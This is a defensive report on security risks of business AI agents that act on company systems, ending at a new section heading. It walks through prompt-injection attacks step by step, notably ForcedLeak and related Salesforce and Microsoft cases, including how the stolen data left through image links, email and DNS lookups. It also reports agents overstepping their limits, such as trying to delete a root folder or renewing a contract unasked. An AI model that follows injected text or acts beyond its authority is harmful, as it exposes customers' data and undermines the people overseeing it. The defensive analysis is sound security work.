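# Security responsibility of product teams that deploy AI agents able to act on business systems

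## What business agents do and how they can be misused

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as "look up order", "update record" or "issue refund". Companies use agents in customer support, sales, finance and IT operations, where the tools connect the model to the systems that manage the company's money, customer records and servers. Like a chatbot with no tools, an agent can give a customer a wrong answer, but it can also change her account.

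Some of the clearest examples are in customer service. Amazon Web Services has added agents that process refunds to Amazon Connect Customer, its product for service departments (PYMNTS, *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds*, 2026). L'Oréal's advisers used to spend ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now they type a prompt (PYMNTS, *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI*, 2026).

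Product teams decide which tools to connect to an agent, for example to send refunds faster or to save advisers clicks, often without involving a security specialist. An outsider who steers the agent can use any of those tools, so the team's choice of features also determines the agent's risks, whether or not the team considers itself responsible for security. It is far from settled how that responsibility should be divided among the product team, a security department and the company that sold the agent.

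### One support request, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a customer emails an online shop to say that her lamp arrived broken, she has moved since ordering it, and she would like a replacement sent to her new address.

Her email is untrusted input, which means any text that an outsider can write or influence and that the agent will read. She is very probably honest, but the shop doesn't control what she writes. The courier's delivery note is also untrusted, as is any writing in the photo she attaches. The "name" field she filled in when she opened her account is untrusted too, even though it is now stored in the shop's database and looks like company data. Most shops also receive untrusted input through more than one channel. Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026), a survey of 3,075 service professionals by a company that sells such agents, found that 83% of service organisations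 with agents run them on five or more channels, most often email, online chat, messenger apps, SMS and phone.

Next the model reads the email along with the shop's standing instructions, the order history and the policy on breakages, all of which reach it as text. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, OpenAI warns that retrieved documents and tool responses can shape an agent's behaviour as directly as a user's instructions do.

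The model then selects a tool by outputting a request with the tool's name and some details filled in, here "create replacement order", the order number and the new address. An agent has no fixed path to follow, unlike ordinary software, which follows steps set by its developers and stops at a case outside its rules. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an orchestration engine picks the tool or knowledge source for each turn of the conversation. Microsoft's *Orchestration with Copilot Studio* explains how builders' written instructions and descriptions affect that choice. The description a support manager types for a tool therefore helps determine what the agent does, just as code would.

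To place the order, the tool presents a credential, which is the key, token or password the agent uses to prove its identity to another system. The order system then checks who is calling (authentication) and what the caller may do (authorisation). Authorisation depends on the permission attached to the credential, meaning what the system allows the credential's holder to read or change. The support agent may therefore have a genuine token but lack permission to change the price of a lamp.

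If the shop gave the agent one credential for all its customers, all its requests reach the order system labelled "support agent", whether the person in the conversation owns the order or has guessed its number. OpenAI's guide recommends that an access request establish who is calling, on whose behalf the agent acts and for what purpose. Many companies don't yet do this. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In 43% of their organisations, agents act under a shared or generic service account, and in 31% under a human user's identity (the categories overlap because many companies use more than one arrangement).

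Finally, the agent's action changes a business system. For example, it creates an order for a lamp, which the warehouse packs, and replaces the address on file. Switching the agent off afterwards does not recall a parcel that has already shipped.

The shop can put two kinds of barrier in front of that last step. A system-side check is a rule that the payment, email or record system itself enforces, whatever the agent requests. For example, the order system might refuse a second replacement for the same order. An approval step requires a person to accept a proposed action before it takes effect. A support employee might review every replacement worth more than £100. A line in the agent's instructions forbidding second replacements is weaker than either barrier, because the model usually follows it but may not. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35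 developers of agent products at IBM. One developer said the central risk of their agent was that it can violate its rules, so the constraints on it "are not really constraints".

### Three causes of a harmful action

Suppose that the shop's agent sends a lamp to somebody who should not have it. This can come about in three quite different ways.

An outsider can misuse an agent through prompt injection, which is text from the outsider that the model treats as an instruction. In a direct injection, the outsider types the text to the agent. For example, a stranger could write to a shop's agent and get it to change the delivery address on another person's order, so that the order goes to the stranger. In an indirect injection, the outsider hides the text in material that the agent reads, such as an attachment or a delivery note. The result can be the same, and the customer whose case the agent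 is handling may know nothing about it. If the agent has other tools, an injection could make it alter a record or send a customer's details to the wrong inbox.

Or the agent may simply have got it wrong. Two customers share a surname, and the model picks the wrong order. Nobody attacked anything. Of the developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, 19 raised inaccuracy as a concern, in particular the way in which small errors compound when an agent takes many steps without supervision. One had built an IT agent that the company's cybersecurity team flagged for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a machine. (The interviewees all worked for one company and had all dealt with agent risks already. The count is of what came up in conversation, and can't be read as a failure rate.)

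Mistakes of this kind may not look like malfunctions. OpenAI describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices and detects that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice work would stop without the service, so the agent tries to pay for a renewal. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody had asked the agent to sign one. An employee would have recognised the new commitment and referred it to someone more senior, while conventional software would have stopped because its rules did not cover renewals.

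The third cause is a missing check in the connected system. Suppose the shop's old web form allowed one replacement per order, and only the form enforced that limit. The order system had no check of its own because nobody could reach it except through the form. The agent's tool calls the order system directly, so a customer who asks for a second replacement lamp gets it. This involves no injection, and it is hardly the model's error, since the agent had no way to know about the limit. The flaw existed before the agent, but the new tool exposed it to customers.

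Real incidents will often mix these. An injection or a mistake leads the agent to make a request, and the system accepts it because a check is missing. It can also be difficult to tell an injection from a mistake afterwards, because the order system's log may show the same credential and call for both. Research can blur the two as well. Lee and colleagues put a concern shared by ten developers under the heading of attacks on an agent's resources, though it includes agents that damage connected systems unintentionally.

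The distinction matters less for limiting the harm, however, because the order system receives a call and a credential but not the reason for the call. A call succeeds if the credential's permissions cover it and no system-side check or approval step stops it, whether an attacker, a muddled surname or an honest customer prompted it. The calls that can succeed determine the agent's blast radius, which is the harm still possible after all enforced controls have worked. If the order system lets the agent change an address only on orders that belong to the customer in the current conversation, neither the injected text nor the mix-up can send another customer's lamp to the wrong address. OpenAI likewise calls for controls that hold both when the agent is mistaken and when someone has manipulated it.

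This is the argument for least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. The rule is much older than language models. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) lists it among security principles that companies should now extend from employees to agents. It suits a team without a security specialist because it works even if the team can't predict which of the three causes will occur.

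The bound has limits of its own:

- It caps the size of the harm and says nothing about the odds. A mistake lands somewhere within the agent's permissions more or less by accident, whereas an attacker looks for the worst thing there and then does it repeatedly. A permission that caused no trouble through a year of ordinary errors may still be a bad one to leave open.
- Reading counts. In another of OpenAI's examples an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. The approval step stops a bad message. It does not undo the reading of a sensitive file, or close any other route by which the contents could leave. Salesforce found that most customer-service agents have access to at least some sensitive data, and a minority to all of it.
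- An agent can do damage with words alone. It can promise the customer a free lamp without calling any tool, and no permission in the order system prevents that.

A team can plan for misuse by writing a threat model, which states who might attack, through which inputs, to cause what effects, and what stops them. The threat model for the lamp could be very short. Anyone with the shop's email address might send a message or attachment to try to get goods shipped to an address they choose, and the order system stops them by checking who owns the order. Writing this mostly requires knowing how the shop handles breakages, which the support team knows and a visiting security specialist would have to ask about.

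### Who builds these agents, and how many companies run them

Product engineers build some business agents. The 35 developers at IBM came from different product teams, and their agents were most commonly for customer support (seven), information technology (seven) and corporate services (six). Operations staff, who run a company's servers and internal systems, also set up agents to help with that work. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 41% of organisations had agents for infrastructure and IT operations. A third group, employees without technical jobs, use no-code builders, which let them describe an agent in everyday language and pick its connections from a list. Microsoft, which sells two such builders, says that non-technical employees created many of the agents now used in the largest American companies.

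The supplier is the company that provides the model or agent platform, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the agent on its own systems. According to OpenAI's guide, whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. This view suits OpenAI as a supplier, but it fits the lamp example fairly well, since only the shop could know that its limit on replacements was in a web form. Within the deployer, the permission owner is the named person responsible for what an agent is allowed to do. An employee who builds an agent in an afternoon with a no-code tool may not know that it should have a permission owner.

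Estimates of how widespread agents are depend heavily on what is counted. Microsoft reports that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies have active agents built with its own low-code and no-code tools. The figure comes from its usage records for 28 days in November 2025, and it counts an agent in production as active if one person used it once, or if it ran once by itself, in that time. This is good evidence that most large American companies have such agents, but it doesn't show how much they depend on them. Salesforce found that 66% of service organisations used agentic AI in spring 2026, up from 39% a year earlier. Its respondents did not know who had commissioned the survey, which makes the result more credible, but they were all service professionals, and service is where one would expect companies to adopt agents first.

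Surveys that define agent use more strictly report lower figures. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, asked whether organisations were scaling agents, a stage beyond experiments and pilots. Among organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% were, up from 27% the year before; among smaller ones, the share stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* points out that the figures are lower within any single business function, with IT the highest at 12%. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), who have nothing to sell, used a US Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responding businesses (a response rate of roughly 10%) in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. They found that 18% of firms used AI of any kind in a business function around the turn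 of the year, which puts an upper limit on the share using agents.

For security, the most useful figure would be the share of companies whose agents can make changes in business systems. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) suggests that this share is small in some industries. Every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited their agents to look-up access, which lets them retrieve information but not take actions. Salesforce's respondents said that 40% of case resolutions involving AI happen without human involvement. The two findings may be compatible, since an agent needs only look-up access to resolve a case by telling a customer where her parcel is. An agent with only that access could not send an order to the wrong address, but it could still tell a stranger where a customer lives.

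## How product decisions set the threat model

Product teams settle most of an agent's threat model when they decide what it reads, what data and systems it can reach, and what it can do without approval from a person or from a rule in the payment, email or record system. The first choice determines which inputs an attacker can use, and the other two determine what effects an attack can have. For example, a shop that limits its agent to looking up orders has settled most of its threat model, even if nobody there has written one. Teams usually make these choices while discussing something else, such as a customer's complaint or a slow screen.

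### How feature requests change the risk

Suppose the lamp shop's support agent can at first only read customers' emails, see the current customer's orders, and email that customer at the address on file. Over the next few months, the team receives three requests.

Warehouse staff want the agent to use order notes, the free-text box where customers write things like "leave it with the neighbour". Anyone who places an order could then put text in front of the model. A menu of delivery options would serve the warehouse nearly as well and wouldn't let customers write instructions to the agent.

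When customers ask to change their phone numbers by chat, a product team can give the agent a tool that changes only the phone number or an "update record" tool with write access to every field. The "update record" tool is quicker to build, and the two look identical in a demonstration. But it also lets the agent change the email address that receives password resets, the customer's discount and her credit limit.

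Finally, a customer wants her invoice sent to her accountant, so the team adds a recipient field to the email tool. This changes what the agent can complete. By itself, the old email tool could at worst send the wrong thing to the address on file. With a free choice of recipient, the agent can send a customer's details to anyone. (She could have downloaded the invoice and forwarded it herself.)

The requests also interact. Suppose the shop turns down the recipient field but grants write access to the whole record. The email tool still sends only to the address on file, but the agent can change that address first. OpenAI advises companies to review tools together as well as individually, and gives the example of access to sensitive data paired with outside email. A team that approves requests one at a time, months apart, will easily miss such a pair.

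Product teams can also easily overlook people who never talk to the agent but can write text that it reads. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents 46 attack scenarios built around ten open-source agent applications. In one scenario for the shop software Shopware, a third-party seller who can post a product review tries to make a customer's shopping agent email him the customer's account and order details. A threat model that lists only the shop's customers as possible attackers would omit this seller.

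A team can't refuse all such requests, because the requested features are often what make the agent worth having. Duffield's *Escaping the Trifecta* (2026) describes an agent that tries to fix each bug report that staff escalate to it. Faults in a live product are hard to fix without the live data, and faults involving other companies' systems are hard to fix without a web search. Access to live data lets the agent reach more data. Web search exposes it to text written by strangers and gives it a way to send data out, since a search query is a message to an outside server. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security vendor Sophos, McKerchar calls this kind of exposure "the architectural cost of usefulness" and says that pilot projects fail when companies constrain agents until they are ineffective. Teams therefore need a way to tell which combinations of features are dangerous.

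### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, offers one. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (alter data or settings somewhere) or communicate externally.

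A new session starts with a fresh context window, the text the model can draw on as it works. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run autonomously. At a minimum, a person should approve its actions, or the company should have another reliable way to validate them.

The properties match the product team's three choices almost one for one, which makes the rule easy to apply in a planning meeting. Meta took the form of the rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Since 2019, Chromium's developers have had a guideline that code should combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*). Browser developers can often avoid the problem by rewriting the code in a safer language, but agent developers cannot, because the weakness is in the model that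 every agent contains. Meta's rule therefore accepts the weakness and restricts the system around it.

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises a user's new mail, searches her inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email containing an injection. Email-Bot reads it, gathers private messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker with its tool for sending email. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it:

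- Email-Bot processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, and the injection never reaches the model.
- Email-Bot has no access to real private data, for example because it runs in a test environment, and the injection finds nothing worth stealing.
- Email-Bot sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, and the stolen messages never leave.

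For an agent that handles a company's support inbox, the only restriction of much use is a limit on which actions it can complete. A shop can't accept mail only from people it trusts, because its customers are strangers, and an agent in a test environment can't tell a customer where her order is. The same will be true of most agents that serve the public, since they have to read what outsiders write and see real accounts.

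In Meta's examples, "removing" a property can mean limiting it with a control outside the model. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant reads the web and holds the user's private details, so it should lack the third property, yet it still makes reservations and pays deposits. It qualifies because the user confirms each action and the assistant visits only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has put together itself. For an internal coding agent with access to production systems, Meta filters the inputs by author. The protection the rule gives therefore depends on these controls, and Meta itself mentions the user who blindly clicks through a warning.

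Meta also says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or spam, or against milder results of an injection, such as misinformation in a reply. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule fits some desirable agents badly, particularly those that work in the background, where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta's examples are all hypothetical and it reports no tests, so the case for the rule rests on reasoning about how injection attacks proceed.

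The phrase "within a session" leaves another gap. An agent may save a note for itself or copy a customer's words into a record, and a later session may load that text as trusted data. In a commentary with the same title as Meta's post, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. The researcher guesses that it doesn't, but considers that state crucial for agents that keep persistent notes. McKerchar compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads in every session. For example, a shop's agent could process strangers' emails in one session on Monday and update accounts from "internal" records in another on Tuesday. Both sessions might comply with the rule, and the agent could still carry out an instruction injected on Monday when it updates the accounts.

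### The lethal trifecta and Willison's objection

Meta also drew on a warning from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison wrote that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching the private data and sending it to the attacker.

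Willison counts any web request a tool can make as external communication, even one that loads an image, because the request can carry stolen data. A link that the agent shows the user can also carry data out if she clicks on it. A team may wrongly believe that its agent can't send anything out because it has no email tool, even though the chat window that displays its answers also loads images from the web.

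But the trifecta only describes data theft. A stranger who persuades the shop's agent to refund somebody else's order to him steals money without needing to see any private data. Willison (2025) acknowledged this limit of his own idea in *New prompt injection papers* and welcomed Meta's rule because "change state" covers such cases.

Willison then objected that Meta's diagram labelled every overlap of two properties "safe", including the overlap of untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state. He argued that this combination can do harm even if the agent has no access to private systems or sensitive data. He also recognized that making an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

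Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule counts access to any sensitive system, whether or not the system or its data are private. An agent without such access may freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only those that don't matter to its user's security, as in a sandbox (an environment closed off from the live systems). Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

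The rule holds up with this reply, but it depends heavily on how a team interprets "sensitive". A refund tool might take an order number and an amount and return only "done". A team could reasonably say that the tool exposes no private data, conclude that its agent has only two of the properties, and let the agent process customers' emails unsupervised. But the payment system is sensitive by Ayzenberg's definition, so the agent has all three. A team that uses the rule should probably count a system as sensitive whenever a wrong entry in it would harm the company or a customer.

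Business agents seldom write to systems where a wrong entry would do no harm. If every write that matters is a write to a sensitive system, an agent that changes company records already has two of the three properties, and the only remaining question is whether it reads untrustworthy inputs. For business agents, the rule therefore becomes simpler and stricter. If outsiders can write text that the agent reads, the agent should not complete anything of value without another decision. This also answers Willison's objection, though it is much less convenient than choosing two of the three properties.

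### Reachable surface and maximum completed effect

"Anything of value" is still vague, since a $5 refund and a deleted customer database both qualify. OpenAI's guide has two terms that help a team be more exact. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required.

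The guide's invoice agent tries to renew a document-signing subscription so that it can continue its work. Its reachable surface includes the payment system, the list of approved vendors and the vendors' accounts. If the payment system checks only the vendor and the amount, the renewal succeeds, and the maximum completed effect is a contract that binds the company. If any new commitment also requires approval from somebody with the authority to sign it, the maximum completed effect shrinks to the payment of a routine invoice. The reachable surface stays the same, because the agent can still submit a payment to the same vendor.

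Meta's Rule of Two would not have caught the renewal. If the company had given the agent only invoices from verified vendors, the agent would have processed no untrustworthy inputs and would have complied with the rule. It would still have tried to renew the subscription, because the attempt was a mistake and did not depend on an injection. Meta lists agent mistakes among the rule's exclusions. The maximum completed effect covers both mistakes and attacks, so it is the better measure for a team that has to plan for both.

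The threat model also has to account for repeated actions. An agent that can issue a $50 refund without approval can usually issue another a minute later. If nobody reviews the refunds until the end of the week, the potential loss is the week's total, which can't be determined from the limit on a single refund.

### A refund agent in numbers

A rough estimate needs only four quantities:

Loss before detection = attempts per day × success rate × refund cap × days to detection

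Suppose attackers make 300 attempts a day, 10% succeed, each success yields the full cap of $200, and the shop notices after seven days. The shop would pay 30 false refunds a day, or $6,000, and lose $42,000 by the time anyone notices.

Lowering the cap to $50 cuts the loss to $10,500. If the finance team also checks refunds every day against the returns and complaints behind them, and stops the agent when they don't match, the loss falls to $1,500. Neither change requires the model to get better at recognising an attack.

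The table adds a column for the case where every attempt succeeds and a row for a daily budget of $1,000, which the payment system enforces across all of the agent's refunds.

| Limits in force | Loss if 10% of attempts succeed | Loss if all attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| $200 cap, detection after 7 days | $42,000 | $420,000 |
| $50 cap, detection after 7 days | $10,500 | $105,000 |
| $50 cap, daily reconciliation | $1,500 | $15,000 |
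| $200 cap, $1,000 daily budget, detection after 7 days | $7,000 | $7,000 |

Of the numbers in this estimate, teams know least about the success rate. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) offers some evidence from customer service. Zhang wrote 100 messages, covering ten kinds of service, in which customers try to talk an agent into refunds and other concessions against policy, and sent them to five models. Two language models graded each reply from 0 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counted as a success for the attacker. After adjustment for the kind of service and the grader, the success rate ranged from 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. At those rates, with the other assumptions unchanged, the shop would lose between $27,300 and $111,300. The rate varied more between kinds of service, from about 2% for the second-hand marketplace to 56% for airline support.

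So 10% is plausible but unreliable. The agents in Zhang's test had no tools, so a "success" was a compliant reply and no money moved. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well resist these particular messages better. But the test tried each message only once, whereas a real attacker can keep rewording a message until it works and then reuse it. In research that Willison summarises, attackers who could keep adapting got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The success rate of attacks on a shop could therefore start near zero and rise close to the rates in the right-hand column of the table.

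The budget is attractive because it limits the week's loss to $7,000 regardless of the success rate or number of attempts, so the team doesn't need to estimate either. With a $200 cap, five refunds use up the day's budget. The cap has a weakness that the budget lacks, because an attacker can take $200 as four refunds of $50 unless the payment system also adds up the refunds on each order.

Honest customers draw on the same $1,000 budget, so a shop that normally refunds $3,000 a day would have to set its budget higher and accept a larger possible loss. An attacker can also use up the budget by mid-morning, after which genuine customers must wait for an employee to handle their refunds. That delay is usually better than losing the money, but the shop should warn its support team in advance.

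The payment system can also limit refunds to the original payment method and to no more than the customer paid. A stranger then gains nothing by triggering a refund on somebody else's order, because the money goes back to the card used to pay for it. He can still cause trouble, and the shop may have to ask customers to return money they never requested, but most of his reason to try is gone.

This mainly reduces the number of attempts in the formula. If nine in ten of the assumed 300 attempts came from people with no purchase of their own, 30 would remain, and the original $42,000 would become $4,200. Those 30 would come from customers who want a refund while keeping the lamp. Each customer can get back at most what she has spent, so she would have to spend $10,000 on lamps before she could steal that amount.

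A reasonable feature request could easily remove the limit. Some customers will have closed the card they paid with, and sooner or later someone will propose letting the agent accept a new one. A stranger could then profit again by giving their own card. The shop could send these cases to an employee instead, since there are probably few of them.

The dishonest customer with a real order is the hardest case, because her refund looks normal. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes this failure formally. The agent's decision is J(q, d), where q is its task and d is the untrusted data it must read to do that task. Some added text, δ, is irrelevant if it doesn't change the correct answer, and a robust agent would reach the same decision with or without it. For the shop, q is "decide whether this refund is due", d is the customer's email, and δ might be a paragraph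 that pressures the agent but has no bearing on whether the lamp was broken. If δ changes the decision from no to yes, the agent has still used the right tool, for the right customer, within the cap and to the original card.

Permissions cannot prevent that, since the agent was permitted to make this refund. The shop can make the refund depend on a record that the customer doesn't write herself, such as the courier's scan of the returned parcel. Or it can let the agent decide on the customer's word alone and accept losses up to the cap and the budget, which may be sensible for a $15 lampshade.

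### Email, record and infrastructure agents

The same three choices apply to agents that handle no money, but the estimate is harder to make because there may be no cap to multiply by and some effects can't be reversed.

An email agent reads whatever anyone sends to the company. It can typically open the whole mailbox, including old threads, attachments and password-reset messages, and it can send messages outside the company. A reply-only rule, under which the agent can answer the sender but can't write to anyone else, stops it from sending phishing emails to the company's customers. The rule doesn't prevent leaks, because in an attack the sender is the attacker and receives the reply. The team also has to limit what the agent can read, so that while answering one person it can open only that person's correspondence. Sending may be more dangerous here than deleting, because deleted messages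 are often recoverable for a while, but nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it.

When an agent updates records, its mistakes are easy to reverse only if the system keeps the old value of every field and no other system has acted on the new one. If the agent changes a supplier's bank account on Tuesday, an employee can change it back on Wednesday, but after Friday's payment run the money has already gone to the wrong account. A changed email address is harmless until someone requests a password reset. For fields like these, the team could give the agent no write access, or have changes take effect only after the customer or supplier confirms them through the old contact details. Repair also depends on knowing which records are wrong, which is difficult if the agent changed thousands of them and most of the changes were correct.

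When an agent writes to a free-text field in a customer record, another agent may later read that text, including any instruction an outsider slipped into it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists lasting corruption of stored state among the risks of agents with tools, and recommends treating tool output as untrusted data, like a web page.

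Even when only employees use an infrastructure agent, outsiders can often influence the tickets, logs and alerts it reads. A visitor to a website, for example, can put text in its error log by requesting a page that doesn't exist. One of the applications that Zhou and colleagues use is an assistant for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers. The assistant has to read event messages to diagnose a fault, but it must not treat anything in them as permission to change access rights. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes a real attack on the coding tool Cline that began with the title of a public bug report and reached the tool's production releases.

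Such an agent can often do most of its work by diagnosing the fault and proposing a change, which an engineer then reviews and applies. If the agent has to run unattended, Willison endorses running it in a sandbox, restricting its outgoing network traffic and keeping cloud credentials away from it. Those measures suit an agent that writes code better than one that restarts servers, which needs a credential to do its work. That credential could allow it to restart servers but not delete them.

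McKerchar names deploying code, changing firewall rules and sending emails as irreversible operations that need a person's explicit approval. An engineer can restore the previous code or firewall rule in minutes, but that doesn't undo what happened in the meantime, such as bad code overwriting customers' data or an intruder getting in while the firewall was open. Similarly, a company can replace a leaked password, but an attacker may already have used it. Deleted data is lost unless there is a backup, and an agent with permission to delete backups could delete that too.

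## How an outsider's message becomes a company action

Free text in a customer record, like the lamp shop's order notes, can reach an agent weeks after an outsider wrote it. In 2025 the security company Noma demonstrated an attack that used such text in Salesforce, software in which sales departments keep their customer records. The attack, which Noma called ForcedLeak, began with a form on a public website, required no login, and ended with customer data on a server that Noma controlled.

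### ForcedLeak, step by step

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature gives a company an enquiry form for its website. Anyone can fill it in, and Salesforce stores the answers as a lead, which is a record of a possible customer. If the company uses Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, employees can then ask an agent about the lead. The attack ran as follows, according to Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*:

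1. The attacker submits the form with an injection in the Description field. Noma picked that field because it accepts long text, enough for several instructions.
2. Salesforce stores the text in the lead record.
3. An employee asks the agent a routine question about the lead.
4. The agent reads the record, answers the question and also follows the injected instructions, which tell it to look up sensitive data on leads.
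5. The agent produces an image link with the data written into the web address. The request for the image carries the data to the attacker's server.

Everything before the last step is ordinary business. The employee asks something she would have asked anyway, and the agent uses access it already has. The attacker can't choose when she asks but doesn't need to, because someone in sales will eventually process a new lead. Noma listed "predictable employee queries" among the causes of the flaw.

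Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have blocked the last step. The policy lists the domains with which Salesforce pages may exchange content, and an attacker's server would not normally be on it. But one listed domain had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Noma said the theft would have been impossible without this gap. The system-side check failed because nobody had kept the list up to date.

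Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. On September 8, Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs, a rule that stops agents from sending output to web addresses outside an approved list. It also regained control of the expired domain. Noma published its findings on September 25. ForcedLeak scores 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of security flaws, up from an initial 9.1, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

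The fix blocked step 5 but not the earlier steps. Salesforce itself described the rule as a control for use "after a successful prompt injection". Administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*.

### The same form with other exits

On April 15, 2026, another security company, Capsule, published two similar attacks. One of them, PipeLeak, used the same Salesforce enquiry form. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes how the agent fetched lead records with one tool and sent them out with its email tool. Trusted URLs didn't help because the data left by email, not through a link. Capsule told VentureBeat that it found no limit on how many records the agent would send (*Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The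 data exfiltrated anyway*, 2026). The employee whose question set off the attack saw no sign of it.

Capsule's other attack, ShareLeak, succeeded against an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The attacker entered the injection in the comments box of a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's product for sharing documents and lists. The agent then collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected lists and emailed them to the attacker through Outlook. In Capsule's test, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent still sent the data. Software meant to catch leaks raised no alert because the agent had permission to send email.

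Microsoft confirmed ShareLeak within two weeks and fixed it in January, and customers had nothing to install. It also published an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). (Claw Times claims that the patch failed to hold. VentureBeat's report, despite its headline, describes no test of the patched version.)

Salesforce acknowledged the injection in PipeLeak but called the way data left "configuration-specific", since customers could have switched on an approval step. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, objected that an agent whose every operation needs a person's approval is "not really an agent", but approval of outgoing emails alone would have given an employee the chance to stop PipeLeak. The default is a stronger ground for criticism, because a sales team that accepted the standard settings had no approval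 step and probably didn't know it needed one. Salesforce later said it had fixed the specific scenario and turned on confirmation for agents' emails by default, according to Claw Times. Its *Security Advisories* show that in August 2025 it had already made the same change for actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password.

In September 2026 the security company Zenity published SalesBleed, an attack that still came in through the enquiry form. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes the attack, which got around Trusted URLs through DNS, the internet's directory for turning domain names into addresses. An attacker who owns a domain can also run its directory server, so if the stolen text is part of a name under that domain, just looking up the name sends the text to the attacker.

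| Attack | Where the outsider's text came in | How the data left | Supplier's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (Agentforce) | Sales enquiry form | Image link to an expired trusted domain | September 8, 2025 |
| ShareLeak (Copilot Studio) | SharePoint form | Outlook email | January 15, 2026 |
| PipeLeak (Agentforce) | Sales enquiry form | Agent's email tool | After publication in April 2026 |
| SalesBleed (Agentforce) | Sales enquiry form | Domain-name lookup | August 18, 2026 |
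| ReLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Email to an employee | Image fetched by Bing, generated documents, or code run by the assistant | September to November 2026 |

The three Agentforce attacks started from the same form but sent data out by three different routes, and Salesforce closed each route after researchers found it. ReLeak, which Cato AI Labs published in December 2026, had three outbound routes of its own. Product teams can expect a supplier's patch to remove one known path, but strangers will still be able to write text that the agent reads while it has access to customer data.

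### Demonstrations and real attacks

All five cases are researchers' demonstrations, and none is known from published evidence to have harmed a company. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists ShareLeak as "Not Exploited", with a Microsoft severity rating of critical and a CVSS score of 7.5. Cato said it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Salesforce declined to tell The Register (2025) whether anyone had abused ForcedLeak.

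Headlines often blur the difference between a flaw that attackers could use and an attack that happened. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* says in its text only that attackers could have stolen data. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has a title that suggests real leaks, but its AI-generated summary describes flaws that Capsule discovered. Anyone who counts such entries to estimate how often companies suffer attacks will get too high a number.

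The researchers also have a commercial interest, since Noma and Capsule both sell products for securing agents. Capsule came out of stealth on the day it published its findings, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). This interest justifies discounting their talk of a crisis, but there is little reason to doubt the flaws themselves, because the suppliers of both affected products acknowledged and fixed them.

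The attack on the coding tool Cline shows that real attackers do this. Theft through a sales agent would also be hard to notice, so a company could have lost its leads this way without knowing it. In PipeLeak the employee saw nothing unusual, and ForcedLeak sent its data to a domain on Salesforce's own list of trusted domains.

### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

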